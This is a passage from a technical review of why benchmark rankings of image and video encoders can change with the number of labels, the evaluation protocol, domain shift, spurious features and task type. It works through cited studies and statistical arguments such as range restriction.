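where c is the error that would remain with unlimited labels and k is how much the model depends on labels. Let model A have c = 10% and k = 300, and model B have c = 14% and k = 200. With 100 labels, A's error is 40% and B's is 34%, so B is better. With 10,000 labels, A's error is 13% and B's is 16%. They cross where √n = (300 − 200)/(14 − 10) = 25, which is at 625 labels.

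If both models had the same c, their curves would never cross, but the gap would shrink until random variation between training runs decided the order. Newell and Deng found something close to this. The gap shrinks because fine-tuning lets a network replace whatever its pre-training got wrong. A linear probe leaves the features frozen, so each model's c depends on them, and large gaps can remain however many labels there are. On NTU-60, with about 40,000 training clips, the nine convolutional video models scored between 16% and 54% when frozen and between 93% and 94% after fine-tuning.

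Recent studies of specialised images have found real reversals in model rankings. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) compares models on radar images, using a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. A radar version of the image model DINOv2 beat the original by 7 points at 10 shots (labelled examples, usually counted per class), by 9 at 25 and by 6 at 50. From 100 shots on, the original was slightly ahead. Each comparison used ten random selections of training images, so an unlucky selection probably doesn't explain the reversal.

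Another radar version was pre-trained on data that included unlabelled images from the same source as the test images. It led every other model by more than 20 points at up to 100 shots, so equal fine-tuning doesn't remove the advantage of such pre-training when labels are scarce. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues specify that the task data must be "sufficient", and they used at least 100,000 examples.

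The order also changed in the satellite study when Guthrie and colleagues used fewer labels. After fine-tuning with all the labels, OlmoEarth led Prithvi by about one point in F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is averaged here over the ten classes. With only 30% of the labels, Prithvi led by almost four points. OlmoEarth's lead is less certain, because some models' scores varied by at least one point between training runs. The top two models, DINOv3 and SatlasPretrain S2, kept their places.

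With very few labels, whether freezing or fine-tuning works better can change from one model to another. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) reports that fine-tuning the last block of a masked autoencoder generally helped. The largest model, however, overfitted so severely when fine-tuned this way that its accuracy was no better than guessing, and a linear probe worked better.

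### Matching the protocol to the use

Direct evaluation is the right test for someone who will use a model exactly as released, and for that user a head start on the task is a real advantage. A person who wants a maths assistant today gains nothing from knowing that another model would be better after 50,000 training examples. Zhang draws the same distinction between leaderboards for immediate use and rankings of how well models adapt. Direct evaluation also suits visual models that need no further training, such as finished classifiers and models like CLIP.

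Someone who plans to keep the encoder frozen needs a ranking based on frozen features, made with the same kind of probe they will use. Some models can only be used frozen. For example, Google's AlphaEarth Foundations, one of the models in the satellite study, is available only as 64 precomputed numbers for each place and year, so nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. Freezing can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the same study, no frozen encoder did as well as a small network trained from scratch on all the labels, but four fine-tuned encoders beat that network using only 30% of the labels.

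Users who plan to fine-tune need a ranking of fine-tuned models, preferably one made with about as many labels as they will have. Marks and colleagues found some evidence for matching the number of labels as well as the method. They ranked 26 models on ImageNet under several protocols and checked which ranking best predicted the order on 11 other datasets. Linear probing did best on average across all the ways of using the models, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Fine-tuning on a small part of ImageNet predicted the order after fine-tuning on the new datasets better than fine-tuning on all of ImageNet did, and they recommend using 10%. They suggest this is partly because the new datasets were much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them took about as many steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet.

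## How far the domain moves and how similar the compared models are

A benchmark can order models wrongly for new images even when researchers match the protocol and the number of labels to the intended use. The new images may be so different from the benchmark's that other features matter, or the compared models may have become so similar in quality that small, unrelated differences decide which comes first. Users need benchmarks made of the right kind of image to address the first problem, but a new benchmark will help less with the second, because nearly equal models are hard to order on any data.

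### Six practical datasets

Kornblith and colleagues found in 2018 that better ImageNet models transfer better, but all 12 of their datasets came from the web, as ImageNet does. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) uses six datasets collected for practical purposes. The tasks are to name animals in automatic wildlife camera pictures, grade eye disease in retinal photographs, identify proteins in microscope images, detect melanoma (a skin cancer), diagnose cassava leaf diseases, and classify land use in satellite images.

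They fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet accuracy ranging from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% (EfficientNet B4). For every model and dataset they searched a grid of training settings and kept the best result, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain much. The table gives rho between ImageNet scores and scores on each dataset for all 19 models. The other columns cover the 14 models above 70% on ImageNet, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

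| Dataset | Rho, all 19 models | Correlation above 70% | Gain per 10 ImageNet points above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Eye disease | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins | 0.65 | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Satellite images | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Over the whole range of ImageNet accuracy, more accurate models generally do better on the six datasets. Above 70% accuracy, roughly the level of the 2014 VGG networks, the gains continue on the protein and wildlife camera datasets but almost stop on the other four. With 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to differ significantly from zero, and none of the six correlations does.

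The satellite result is a ceiling effect, since most models score above 99%. The eye disease score has more room to improve, and Fang and colleagues raised it by about 3 points just by varying the colour, angle and position of the training pictures more. On the fitted line, a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to only 0.1 points on this task. When they also used extra training data and larger images, ResNet-50 scored 89.6, the same as Inception-ResNet v2, which is four points better on ImageNet. A team in the public competition the dataset was made for scored 92.7 with a single Inception-ResNet v2, so neither network had reached its limit.

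Changing the pre-training data also helped on some datasets. Fang and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer ViT-B/16, one pre-trained on ImageNet and the other on CLIP's captioned web images. The CLIP version was 5.7 points better on the wildlife camera dataset and 5.1 points better on the protein dataset, but 0.5 points worse on the eye disease dataset. The largest CLIP model had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.4%, and beat all 19 of the original models on every dataset, so picking the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have been a good choice.

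Fang and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the images. When they fine-tuned their models on CIFAR-10, a web dataset from that study, they found the same strong correlation. They also measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the features a network extracts from two image collections. The average distance was 185 for the six practical datasets and 104 for the 12 web datasets.

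Distance from ImageNet explains less among the six datasets. The protein images are the farthest away, at 231, but gain the most from better ImageNet models. The cassava images are ordinary colour photographs of leaves and gain almost nothing. The rank correlation between distance and the rho in the table is 0.26. If distance alone made rankings fail, the correlation should be clearly negative, though six datasets are too few to settle the matter.

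### Nine ecology tasks

Stevens (2025) goes further in *BioBench*, writing that ImageNet accuracy "no longer predicts performance on scientific imagery". BioBench combines nine ecology tasks, such as recognising individual beluga whales, classifying plankton in microscope images and identifying animal behaviour in drone footage. Stevens trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of 46 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from 11 model families. Most tasks use macro-F1, a score that counts rare and common classes equally.

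ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in BioBench scores (95% interval 20% to 58%). The rank correlation (rho) between the two was 0.55 across all checkpoints (0.45 to 0.64) and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet (0.15 to 0.65). Among checkpoints above 75%, rho was below 0.25 on three individual tasks.

Stevens and Gu (2025) go too far in *BioBench Leaderboard* when they write that rankings above 75% "become noise", because the interval for 0.42 excludes zero. That interval also includes 0.55, so the drop from 0.55 to 0.42 could be chance. In another passage, the BioBench paper gives the drop as 0.82 to 0.55, with no intervals. The figures of 0.55 and 0.42 are safer to use because they come with intervals and significance tests, although the interval around 0.55 looks narrow compared with the range of about 0.3 to 0.7 that a standard formula gives for 46 models.

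Stevens also converts rho into a chance of picking the wrong model, using (1 − ρ)/2. This gives about 22% for all checkpoints and 30% for the strong ones. But that formula belongs to Kendall's tau, not to rho. If the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, rho corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

and the share of pairs in the wrong order is arccos(r)/π, as before. A rho of 0.55 then gives r = 0.57 and 31% of pairs, and a rho of 0.42 gives r = 0.44 and 36%. ImageNet is therefore a worse guide than the paper's percentages suggest, but it also deteriorates less among strong models, by 5 percentage points instead of 8.

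The correlation also depends on which checkpoints are compared. For the best checkpoint of each of the 11 families, the published scores give a rho of 0.92 between ImageNet and the BioBench average. SigLIP 2, a Google model that matches images to text, comes first on both, so using ImageNet to choose one model for all nine tasks would have worked well.

SigLIP 2 is often not the best choice for a single task. Among these 11 models, it leads only on recognising the behaviour of mammals in web videos. On identifying fungi it scores 39.0, while BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of organisms, scores 51.0 despite being nine points lower on ImageNet. BioTrove, another biology model, scores only 45.3% on ImageNet but also beats SigLIP 2 on fungi, with 41.6. The ImageNet gaps are too large for these reversals to be due to chance. The biology models were trained on the right kind of picture for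 this task, an advantage that their ImageNet scores don't reflect.

### How a narrow range of models lowers a correlation

Both studies found lower correlations after leaving out the weaker models. This would happen even if ImageNet were as informative about strong models as about weak ones, an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

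Suppose that a model's downstream score is a straight-line function of its benchmark score plus random scatter. Put both scores on a scale where their standard deviation is 1. If their correlation is r, the line accounts for r² of the downstream variance and the scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only strong models, so that the standard deviation of the benchmark scores shrinks to u. The line then contributes only u²r², while the scatter is as large as before. The new correlation is

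r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Halving the spread of the models (u = 0.5) lowers a correlation of r = 0.80 to 0.40/√(0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.55, even though the line and the scatter around it haven't changed.

For BioBench, the formula needs u = 0.7 to produce the whole drop in rho from 0.55 to 0.42. The real u is probably smaller. At least five of the 46 checkpoints score below 60% on ImageNet, the lowest of them 33.9%, while the highest score listed is 88.9%. Even if those five were the only ones below 75%, and the other 41 were spread as widely as possible between 75% and 88.9%, u would be about 0.55. The expected rho would then be about 0.34, which is lower than the observed 0.42. Range restriction could therefore explain all of BioBench's drop. (It could also explain most or all of a drop from 0.82 to 0.55, which would need a u of 0.46.)

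The narrower range of ImageNet accuracy explains less of the fall in correlation that Fang and colleagues found. The standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy is 8.1 points for all 19 models and 3.9 for the 14 with accuracy above 70%, so the ratio u is 0.48. Across all 19 models, the share of variance that ImageNet accuracy explains corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.75 over the six datasets. The range-restriction formula predicts a fall to about 0.48 for the 14 models, but their average correlation is 0.18.

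Much of the remaining difference may be chance, because correlations based on 14 models are very imprecise. In an appendix, Fang and colleagues added six models, of which only two were above 70%. Those two, at 83.6% and 85.5%, are newer and stronger than nearly all the others. Including them raised the six correlations to between 0.23 and 0.63 and doubled their average to 0.39, so the finding that gains have stopped is fragile.

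Another of their analyses avoids the problem by using the same 19 models throughout. They tested how well a model's average score on five of the practical datasets predicts its rank on the sixth. The average rho over the six datasets is 0.70, compared with 0.55 when ImageNet is the predictor. The difference is large for wildlife cameras (0.93 against 0.58) and eye disease (0.70 against 0.30), but there is almost no difference for melanoma, and ImageNet is the better predictor for satellite images.

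Since the models are the same, a narrow range can't explain why ImageNet predicts less well. The practical datasets share something that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. This may be how easily each model's publicly released weights can be fine-tuned, rather than a property of the images, since Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on all six datasets.

People usually choose among the leading models, so the lower correlation applies to their choice. But it doesn't imply that each additional point of ImageNet accuracy has become less informative.

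### A large shift that leaves the order alone

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) changes images far more drastically than a new camera would. It takes pictures from ImageNet's validation set, groups them into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat", and applies six artificial distortions at five strengths. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.

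The distortions were made this strange because large web collections already contain the noise and blur of ImageNet-C, an older set of distorted ImageNet pictures. How far a domain has moved depends on the model's training data. Blur is a shift for a network trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, but not for one trained on billions of web images.

Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the older and newer sets was 0.66, which means the two sets rank about 17% of model pairs in opposite order. Tau would probably have been higher if weaker models had been included, because the 60% cut-off restricts the range of scores.

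The paper lists scores for 16 classifiers on ordinary ImageNet and on LAION-C. Their accuracy ranges from 77.3% to 90.1% on ImageNet and from 19.2% to 67.5% on LAION-C. Rho between the two, calculated from the published scores, is 0.96. It is still 0.89 for the ten models above 85% on ImageNet, which lie within five points of one another. So a very large shift can leave the order of even closely matched models nearly unchanged.

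These classifiers received no further training, the test pictures came from ImageNet itself, and the LAION-C scores are averages over all the distortions. On individual distortions, the order of some models reverses. BEiT-v2-L, a transformer with 87.4% on ImageNet, scores 11.8% on pictures covered with geometric shapes, while a ResNet-50 with 81.2% on ImageNet scores 21.2%. On pictures covered with small patches of other images, the transformer scores 43.8% and the ResNet-50 scores 7.0%.

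### Features that mislead after the shift

A ranking can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on the new data. This happens when models rely on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model could therefore miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

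A small example shows when such a feature reverses a ranking. Suppose that classifiers must tell cows from camels, and can use the animal's shape or the background. Shape gives the right answer for 80% of pictures everywhere. Background gives it for 90% of the original pictures, because most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, and for q% of the new ones. A classifier that goes by background for a share w of pictures, and by shape for the rest, has

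original accuracy = 80 + 10w

new accuracy = 80 + (q − 80)w

Relying more on the background always improves accuracy on the original data. If q is 85, it also improves accuracy on the new data, so the classifiers keep their order even though the background has become less reliable. If q is 50, it lowers accuracy and the order reverses. A classifier that uses only the background then falls from 90% to 50%, while one that uses only shape stays at 80%. The ranking holds as long as the background remains more reliable than shape. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion, that the ranking changes only if the misleading correlation reverses in the new data or weakens enough.

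In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no useful relationship between models' performance at different hospitals. They took ten copies of one network, pre-trained from different random starts, and retrained only the last layer of each. They did this for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random seeds each time, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

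For nearly every copy of the network, longer training raised accuracy on the original hospitals slightly and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Accuracy on the original hospitals and the new one rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the original hospitals came with lower accuracy on the new one. Teney and colleagues also found reversals of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

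They think earlier studies missed the downward trends because of which models those studies compared. When the researchers kept only classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with almost the same accuracy on the original data and very different accuracy on the new data. They criticise another study that reported no correlation after training every model to its highest accuracy on the original data, which left all the models between 98% and 99%. This is an extreme case of range restriction, which can hide a negative relationship as easily as a positive one.

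The evidence from Camelyon17 is narrower than the paper's title may suggest, because its classifiers are variants of one network at different stages of training. It is a good reason not to use accuracy on the original data alone to decide when to stop training, but it is weaker evidence for choosing between encoders from different laboratories, which differ in many more ways.

Sanyal and colleagues also trained models on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, in which colour is a spurious clue, and gave some of the training pictures wrong labels. Enough wrong labels made the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data negative, but only if training continued until the models had fitted those labels.

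Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, because more features become misleading as the data moves further away. LAION-C doesn't fit this well, since accuracy there fell by 22 to 62 points but the models' order hardly changed. The cow example suggests that the order depends on whether the shift makes features that the better models rely on misleading. A drastic distortion may instead make every feature harder to use.

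### Benchmarks that contain no misleading features

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) weakens part of the case for stable rankings. Researchers had built many datasets with distribution shifts to test whether models rely on spurious features. If a shift makes such features harmful, models that exploit them should do better than others before the shift and worse after it. Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance. They proved that when those conditions hold, there is no accuracy on the line, which is a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy before and after the shift. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they consider these datasets misspecified, meaning that the datasets don't test what their makers intended.

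Salaudeen and colleagues advise preferring benchmarks on which models' accuracies before and after the shift do not fall on a line, Stanford HAI reports. This is sensible for testing whether a model resists spurious features, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often ImageNet rankings hold, since it selects the datasets on which they fail. If the shifts users meet are mostly harmless to rankings, the usual datasets are representative and their agreement is evidence that rankings usually hold. Nobody has drawn a random sample of practical shifts that could show how common the harmful ones are. Salaudeen and colleagues propose looking for natural events that change which features go together, such as a pandemic.

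A harmful shift can also affect only part of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such parts with OODSelect, a program that gives each test image a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to minimise the correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the selected images, while keeping the number of selected images near a target.

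A search like this might find a negative correlation by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and tested the result on others. The correlation stayed positive on random selections of images and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so neither small samples nor difficulty alone explains the reversal.

On wildlife pictures from a new camera location, the correlation across models was 0.89 for all the images but −0.77 for a selection of up to 1,000 of them (about 16%). The selected pictures tended to show partly hidden animals or to come from infrared cameras. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 for a selection containing 77% of the images. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the correlation clearly reversed with OODSelect for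 only about 6% of the test sketches.

The ranking can reverse on 77% of the images but not on the whole set if models differ much more on the remaining 23%. Suppose the best model overall scores 3 points lower than the worst on the 77%, and 30 points higher on the other 23%. Its overall lead is then 0.23 × 30 − 0.77 × 3 = 4.6 points. In the X-ray data, models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A clinic that treats many such patients could pick a worse model by following the ranking, even if its X-rays came from the same machines as the rest.

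## Finer distinctions and different tasks

A benchmark can also misrank models when the images stay the same and only the question about them changes. If pre-training keeps some kinds of information and discards others, the best model depends on which kind a task needs. Any sound benchmark would rank the best model for every task first if representations instead differed only in overall quality.

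### How pre-training discards information

Contrastive pre-training pushes a network to give two altered versions of one input similar features. Write x for a clip, T for the alteration and f for the encoder. If the training succeeds completely, then

f(Tx) = f(x)

and the features are invariant to T. This is useful when T changes nothing that matters, such as a slight shift in brightness. But a classifier trained on frozen features sees only f(x). If x and Tx belong to different classes, it has to give both the same answer and gets one of them wrong, so it can't score above 50% on such pairs however many labels it has. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) makes the general point that presuming the wrong invariances can hurt downstream performance.

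GDT, the video model that ranked first on UCF-101, learned to treat a clip and its reversal as the same. This does little harm on UCF-101, where archery played backwards still looks like archery. But on Something-Something-v2, a reversed clip of someone moving a cup to the left looks like someone moving it to the right, and in gymnastics, a reversed forward giant circle looks like a backward one. Thoker and colleagues think this is why GDT does less well on these datasets. It came fifth of nine on Something-Something-v2 and second to last on the bar circles of UB-S1.

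CtP's network instead had to estimate the position and size of an image patch as it moved from frame to frame. Features that ignored direction would have failed at this, and the static background was no help. CtP finished just behind GDT on UCF-101 but well ahead of it on UB-S1.

Both results come from fine-tuning, which can restore lost information. The contrast is larger with frozen features. GDT is twice as accurate as CtP on UCF-101, but the two are nearly level on Something-Something-v2, at 11.9% and 12.2%. Thoker and colleagues also measured how similar different networks' representations of the same Kinetics clips are. GDT's features resembled those of the supervised model, unlike CtP's. A test built on Kinetics-like categories therefore favours GDT, though CtP's features are useful for other tasks.

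The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing finished models that differ in many ways. A direct test would pre-train GDT twice, with and without reversed clips, and change nothing else. Some scores also don't fit the explanation well. After fine-tuning, GDT was much better at telling forwards from backwards than a network that started from random weights, so it had either kept some information about direction or regained it easily. AVID-CMA came last on Something-Something-v2 but second on UB-S1, although both benchmarks depend on direction.

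The same invariance can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. Unlike MoCo, VideoMoCo learned to give a clip similar features when some frames are missing. Thoker and colleagues suspect this invariance is why VideoMoCo does worse than MoCo on the gymnastic leaps of FX-S1. But VideoMoCo scores 19.5% on Something-Something-v2 with frozen features, the best of the nine, while MoCo scores 7.4%.

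### Thirteen image models on forty tasks

Image researchers had met the same problem earlier. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) compared 13 self-supervised models on 40 tasks. All 13 used the convolutional network ResNet-50 and had learned from ImageNet's images without labels. Their linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 59.5% to 75.3%.

The tasks required more than naming an object. In object detection, a model must also draw a box around each object. The other two kinds of task require a prediction for every pixel. Segmentation assigns each pixel to a category such as "wall" or "bed", and surface-normal estimation gives the direction the surface faces at that pixel. The table gives rho, calculated from the published results, between the models' ImageNet scores and their scores on some of the tasks.

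| Task | Rho with ImageNet | Best of the thirteen |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, full training sets, frozen (average of 11 datasets) | 0.89 | DeepCluster-v2 |
| Recognition, full training sets, fine-tuned (same 11) | 0.78 | DeepCluster-v2 |
| Recognition, 20 images per class (average of 10 datasets) | 0.81 | BYOL |
| Skin lesions, 20 images per class | −0.16 | MoCo-v1 |
| Object detection, mostly frozen | 0.50 | SimCLR-v2 |
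| Object detection, fine-tuned | 0.27 | BYOL |
| Surface normals | 0.46 | SimCLR-v2 |
| Segmentation | 0.19 | PCL-v1 |

With 13 models, rho has to reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero. Three of the eight values reach that threshold, and all three are averages over ordinary recognition datasets. SwAV, the best model on ImageNet, came third from last on skin lesions with 47.1%, while MoCo-v1, second to last on ImageNet, came first with 53.8%. The margins of error are about half a point, so chance doesn't explain this reversal. Ericsson and colleagues point out that skin lesions have texture but little of the object structure found in ImageNet.

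The segmentation result is weaker evidence. PCL-v1 did badly at recognition and came first at segmentation, but eight of the 13 models scored between 0.294 and 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small random differences in training could have decided their order.

Ericsson and colleagues suggest that recognition and the spatial tasks make opposite demands. To recognise a dog, a model benefits from features that stay the same when the dog moves across the picture. To outline the dog, it needs features that move with it. If T shifts the picture, the second property is

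f(Tx) = T f(x)

which mathematicians call equivariance. A network that averages its features over all positions gains invariance to such shifts but loses the position. A linear probe on ImageNet doesn't penalise that loss.

Self-supervised features may also lose colour information. Ericsson and colleagues reconstructed pictures from each model's features by searching for an image that gave nearly the same features as the original. Reconstructions from a supervised network had much cleaner colours than those from the self-supervised networks. The likely cause is that self-supervised pre-training heavily distorted the colours of its training images and rewarded networks for ignoring the change, though they didn't test this by removing the distortion. If they are right, these features are risky for any task where the answer depends on colour.

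### From kingdoms to species

Finer categories make similar demands, because the details that separate two species may be too small to matter for telling a bird from a lorry. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained the contrastive method SimCLR on four datasets of different kinds. They then compared a linear probe trained with all the labels to a network trained from scratch on the same labels.

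| Dataset | Content | SimCLR, frozen (%) | Supervised (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 50.1 | 53.9 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 64.4 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| iNat21 | 10,000 species | 49.3 | 79.1 | 29.8 |

The fourth dataset, of satellite images, had a gap of 5.7 points on a different metric. The gap is widest on the dataset with the finest categories. Cole and colleagues also examined granularity within each dataset by keeping the trained classifiers but counting an answer as correct if it fell in the right broader group, such as family or kingdom. On iNat21, the two models did about equally well at the kingdom level, and SimCLR fell further behind at each finer level.

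Part of that pattern is arithmetic. Suppose that a share q of each model's wrong answers at species level still name the right kingdom. A model with species accuracy a then has a kingdom accuracy of

a + q(1 − a)

and the gap between two models shrinks from a₁ − a₂ to (1 − q)(a₁ − a₂). If q is 0.95, a gap of 30 points between species becomes one of 1.5 points between kingdoms. This would happen to any two models that mostly confuse related species, so the narrowing alone isn't evidence of a special weakness in contrastive learning. The comparison across datasets is better evidence, although the datasets differ in more than granularity.

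The colour distortion may again be one cause, since colour can distinguish two species. Cole and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the gap, because the gap also grew with finer labels on ImageNet, for which researchers had tuned the distortions. They suspect that the contrastive goal itself favours coarse features. A network can usually pick out the matching picture among many others by its overall appearance, so training does little to make it learn details such as the shape of a beak.

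An experiment by Cole and colleagues bears more directly on whether representations differ only in quality. They joined the features of two networks and trained one linear classifier on both. SimCLR features learned from iNat21 scored 50.6% on iNat21. Adding SimCLR features learned from ImageNet raised this to only 52.0%. Adding supervised ImageNet features raised it to 55.3%, even though those features scored only 43.4% on their own. The supervised features evidently contained information about species that the iNat21 features lacked, since features that were merely worse should have added little.

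This study mainly compares one self-supervised method with supervision, so it doesn't rank many models. In a smaller comparison on iNat21, BYOL did better than MoCo and SimCLR but was still about 25 points behind the supervised network. The weakness is also largely limited to frozen features. When labels were plentiful, a fine-tuned SimCLR network did about as well as one trained from scratch.

### Motion and appearance in current video models

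Current encoders are much stronger, and researchers have begun to probe them for specific kinds of information. In *GTASA*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) used a video game to produce clips in which every person's exact position is known. They trained attentive probes on six frozen encoders. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 had learned from video, and DINOv2 from still images only. The other three are the visual parts of models that answer in words. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the 11 tasks, averaged so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

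| Question | Chance | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE V2 | DINOv2 | VideoLLaMA3 | InternVL2.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone move? | 50 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 60.5 |
| Did this person turn? | 50 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 |
| How far is this person from the camera? | 33 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 79.4 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.3 |
| How many people are there? | 25 | 53.4 | 43.5 | 54.3 | 71.0 | 65.9 | 45.2 |
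| Which of two people is closer to the camera? | 50 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 54.1 | 54.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Is one person in front of, behind or beside another? | 50 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

DINOv2 is about 15 points behind the two video encoders at detecting movement and more than 20 points behind at detecting a turn, but it scores highest for distance from the camera, by a small margin. The reversal is much larger in counting people, where VideoMAE V2, which is second at detecting movement, comes last, 27.5 points behind VideoLLaMA3. Cudlenco and colleagues conclude that the advantage in motion comes from learning from video rather than from self-supervision in general, since DINOv2 is also self-supervised. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't fully isolate the cause.

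Results on real footage are similar. In *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models*, Orlova, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026) trained small output networks on frozen encoders for three tasks: naming the actions in Something-Something-v2, following objects with a box in Waymo's driving videos, and following single points through everyday videos. Higher is better in every column.

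| Encoder | Learned from | Actions | Objects | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVM | Video | 66.7 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| V-JEPA | Video | 66.0 | 73.3 | 67.1 |
| VideoMAE | Video | 62.7 | 74.9 | 70.5 |
| 4DS | Video | 57.6 | 75.9 | – |
| DINOv3 | Images | 55.9 | 78.8 | 38.6 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 52.2 | 51.7 | 42.4 |
| DINOv3 with a temporal module | Images | 66.4 | 94.9 | 73.3 |

The first five encoders rank in exactly the opposite order on objects as on actions, although RVM and V-JEPA are practically tied on objects. DINOv3 is the best of the six plain encoders at tracking objects but the worst at tracking points, where its score is almost 30 points below those of the video models.

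For the last row, Orlova and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen but added a module that passes information from one frame to the next, and trained that module on each task. Most of DINOv3's deficit disappeared. Its features for single frames must have contained much of what the tasks needed, but an encoder that processes each frame separately can't link features across frames. The video encoders received no such module, so the comparison with them isn't equal.

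The ranking of video encoders also changes with the task. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to VideoMAE-v2 and two sizes of V-JEPA 2. They measured how often each probe rated a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. VideoMAE-v2 was better at recognising camera movements such as panning and zooming, with 93.8% against 91.0% and 90.2% for the two V-JEPA 2 models. V-JEPA 2 was better at spotting abnormal events, with 68.4% against 62.1%. Musa and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training goals, since VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs hidden pixels and V-JEPA 2 predicts the features of hidden regions, but this is a guess because they compared only two kinds of model.

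### Tasks on which every model fails

In the last two rows of the game-video table, all six encoders are within five points of chance, and the probes' scores vary by one to three points between training runs. VideoLLaMA3 is nominally first at both tasks, but its lead means almost nothing. Since no encoder is clearly better than the others at such a task, a low rank correlation between the task and ImageNet would not be evidence that choosing a model by its ImageNet score leads to the wrong choice.

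Intuitive physics is another example. Musa and colleagues tested whether their probes could separate possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or passing through another. On IntPhys 2, a set of artificial videos, the probes scored close to chance at every layer of all three encoders.

Such failures depend partly on the test. Other researchers had decoded physical plausibility from video models on the first, simpler version of IntPhys. Musa and colleagues also averaged the features over the whole clip and used a linear probe, so they could have missed information stored in a more complicated form. In the game videos, the probes could estimate one person's distance from the camera quite well, and two such distances would often be enough to tell who is closer. The encoder may therefore have kept both people's positions while the probe had trouble comparing them.

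A ranking can be meaningful even when all the models perform poorly. In *Frozen Forecasting*, Walker, Vélez and colleagues (2025) trained a separate generator for each of nine frozen models to continue videos, then read predictions such as depth from the continuations. Depth varied over time at least 17 times as much in reality as in any model's predictions. Yet the models differed widely in how closely the overall distribution of their predictions matched reality, and WALT, a video-generation model, came much closer than the others.

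### Where a single factor is enough

One could still argue for a single underlying quality because performance on different tasks is mostly related. Among language models, a single factor explained 70% of the variation in benchmark scores even before the models were trained on the tasks. Visual models might have a similar factor, with reversals in ranking being exceptions.

How much such a factor settles depends on how closely the tasks correlate. If every pair among k tasks has the same correlation r, the largest common factor explains a share of

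(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. With 24 tasks, a share of 70% corresponds to r = 0.69. By the same normal approximation as before, two tasks with that correlation still put about 26% of model pairs in opposite order. A factor can therefore explain most of the variation and still leave someone with one particular task in considerable doubt.

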